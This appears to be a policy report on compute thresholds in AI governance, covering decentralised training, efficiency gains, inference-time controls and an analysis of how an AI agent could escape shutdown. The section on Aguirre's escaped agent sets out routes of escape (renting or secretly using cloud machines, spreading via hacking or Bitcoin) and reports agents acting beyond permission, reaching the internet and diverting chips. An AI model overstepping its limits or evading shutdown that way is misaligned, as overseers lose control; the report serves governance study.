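By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading models. Their computation was growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will last, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble an enormous number of machines. Kryś and colleagues estimate that startups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than 4,000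 times as much on clusters in 2026 alone.

A decentralised network could, however, make a law hard to enforce without catching up with the leaders. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, performed about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. At that speed it would reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 129 days. A company, Covenant AI, runs Templar, so regulators would know whom to contact. In a fully decentralised network, which nobody had achieved by mid-2025, machines could join without approval, and training would continue when some dropped out. Kryś and colleagues warn that there might be no way to shut such a network down.

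*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that large training runs may become undetectable within a decade. It cites Mueller, who is more sceptical and argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of all such computing. That would be true if any collection of machines could train a leading model, but for now very few can.

### Why the same ability needs less computation each year

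Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Chips of a given speed also become cheaper, so the cost of that result falls faster than the number of operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of image-recognition programs. Training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

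Two measured trends account for most of this fall. The computation needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, a drop of about 40-fold over four years. In the same period, the amount of computation a dollar buys quadrupled, doubling about every two years. Together, these trends lower the cost about 160-fold, close to the 200-fold fall from $1,000 to $5.

For current models Ansari gives a faster rate, a threefold fall each year in the training computation needed for a fixed level of ability. Suppose an ability needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. After *t* years:

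operations needed = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>

The table also shows how long the training would take a customer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in practice.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 289 days | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 96 days | Yes |
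| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 32 days | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11 days | No |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 days | No |

After four years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 81. A developer willing to wait 289 days would need about 123 chips, few enough to fit in one room. The exact rate makes little difference to the conclusion. If the requirement halved every nine months, the run would need 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after four years, still well below the EU threshold.

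A fixed threshold therefore stops matching the ability that lawmakers meant it to cover. They could cut it to a third every year, but the rule would then cover more and more developers, including universities and small companies with harmless projects. If they leave it unchanged, it will still cover the largest new models, but smaller models with the abilities of older ones will fall below it.

### The largest owners gain too

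Pilz and colleagues reply that efficiency also helps those who are ahead. They distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given ability, from a performance effect, where the same money buys more ability.

Suppose a leading developer can use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and a small company can use 10<sup>24</sup>. If algorithms become 81 times as efficient over four years, the small company can then train a model that would once have needed 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost as good as the leader's old one. But the leader can now train a model that would once have needed 8.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>, still a hundred times as much. In practice, leaders have also increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

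Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Overseeing a few companies can then address the most severe risks, at least for a time, and gives everyone else a warning of which abilities will soon be widely available.

They name several limits to this. A leader's advantage shrinks where further improvement has little use, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A better model also may not protect people from a weaker one that can already cause serious harm. In biology, for instance, even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design. Some specialised models also need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train, a millionth of the threshold in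 the revoked US order.

A company can also lose its lead by publishing its model's weights or having them stolen. Publication may spread abilities faster than gains in efficiency do. If the computation needed for an ability falls threefold each year, it takes about 25 months to fall to a tenth, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, probably because well-funded companies train them on large clusters and then give them away. A government that wants to slow this spread would have to address the decision to publish, since waiting for a small developer to cross a threshold would be too late.

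### Computation and tools added after training

The abilities of a finished model also depend on how people use it. One method is to let it try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts work well for tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a test system. None of the extra computation counts towards a training threshold. Ansari reviewed the EU, US and UK instruments and found that none places a duty on inference.

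Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements of this kind "non-model gains" and divide them into three types:

- **Inference gain** comes from more computation at the time of use. With one such technique, a model of only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools and software around the model. Google's Big Sleep combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
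- **Asset gain** comes from things the developer never had, such as a government's secret data or military hardware.

A developer can test its model before release but can't anticipate every tool that others will connect to it. Once someone has worked out a good arrangement of tools, others can copy it with almost no effort.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that rules for models should be kept and extended. They suggest further rules for companies that build systems on top of models, for agents and for cloud providers, along with continued testing after release. They acknowledge the objection that most impressive systems still used a leading model, so the model would remain the best place to intervene. They answer that cheaper tools let less capable models do more, so more people can reach a dangerous level of capability. Most of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, a model developer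 that might welcome sharing its duties with others, but their argument doesn't depend on their employer.

A cloud provider could look for unusual bursts of inference, but it is unclear whether misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use. Reading customers' requests would reveal more, but may not be legal or commercially workable at the necessary scale. These signals would probably be most useful in combination, for example when a burst of computation coincides with a warning from an automatic filter.

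Ansari graded 20 mechanisms that regulators could require at the time of use, including usage records, output filters, limits on request rates and shutdown procedures. Fifteen are already available as commercial products. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate when a state itself operates the model.

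The grades are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. The grades are for services run by large companies. Someone who retrains a model can remove the controls inside it, though a provider's external filters may still work. For a model on a private machine, Ansari falls back on controlling the chips, but most of the mechanisms for doing that do not exist yet.

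### Aguirre's escaped agent

The routes described so far involve people who want to avoid control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Gulf News how an AI agent might avoid control on its own. It could contact a cloud provider and arrange to run on outside machines, either paying for them itself or using them without the knowledge of whoever pays. It could then spread by breaking into more hardware or obtaining money such as Bitcoin. Its developer could no longer shut it down, and Aguirre, describing the agent's position, said there would be "no one to turn you off".

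This requires several things to happen together.

| Condition | Observed so far? |
|---|---|
| The agent pursues its task in ways its developer forbids | Yes, at OpenAI in 2026 |
| It reaches the internet without permission | Yes, in the same incidents |
| It gets the use of outside machines | Yes, at Modal in July 2026 |
| It installs a capable model on them | Only in experiments |
| Those machines have enough suitable chips | Not in any reported escape of a leading model |
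| It can keep paying, or keep stealing | In part. Alibaba's ROME diverted chips to mining, but nobody has shown an agent covering its own costs |
| The people who control the machines fail to notice, or refuse to act | For days, but no reported case of an agent surviving independently for long |

The first three conditions have occurred in a single series of events, so the scenario is more than speculation. The fourth matters most, and the July agents did not meet it. Stealing a closed model's weights would be difficult, but an agent based on an open-weight model could download another copy of itself.

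Aguirre overstates one point, because a rented machine still has an owner, who can switch it off as easily as OpenAI could. The developer can no longer do it alone. The agent is safe from shutdown only while nobody recognises it, or if its host is in a country that won't cooperate. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who considers runaway replication unrealistic for now, also describes the second possibility, saying that if models could copy themselves, people might shut one down only to see it appear in Russia.

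Dario Amodei of Anthropic is less reassured. In a September 2026 essay calling for the industry to slow down, he wrote that a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet might be six to twelve months away. No agent has yet met all the conditions in the table.

### What central control still covers

Most new general abilities still first appear in models built on the largest clusters. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because these companies can adopt any useful method that the decentralised projects invent. A government that controls the largest clusters can therefore require tests before such models are released, although a small specialised model may escape testing.

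Central control also covers uses that need a data centre, such as a service for millions of people or an attack by tens of thousands of agents. Extra computation at the time of use makes these uses even more dependent on data centres, since 100 attempts at every problem take about 100 times as much computation as one. But an attacker who needs to succeed only once can run those attempts on a small number of chips.

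Central control cannot keep an ability exclusive. Measurements from 2026 indicate that the public gets an open-weight model with similar hacking ability roughly half a year after the leading developers have one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap gives defenders less time. Google can repair its software in that time, but schools, hospitals and water companies may need years, according to Gulf News. The largest developers' lead therefore offers them little protection unless someone helps them use it.

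Some defences don't depend on where the model ran. Goemans and colleagues mention a US plan that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Such a supplier can refuse a dangerous sequence even if the customer designed it on a private computer.
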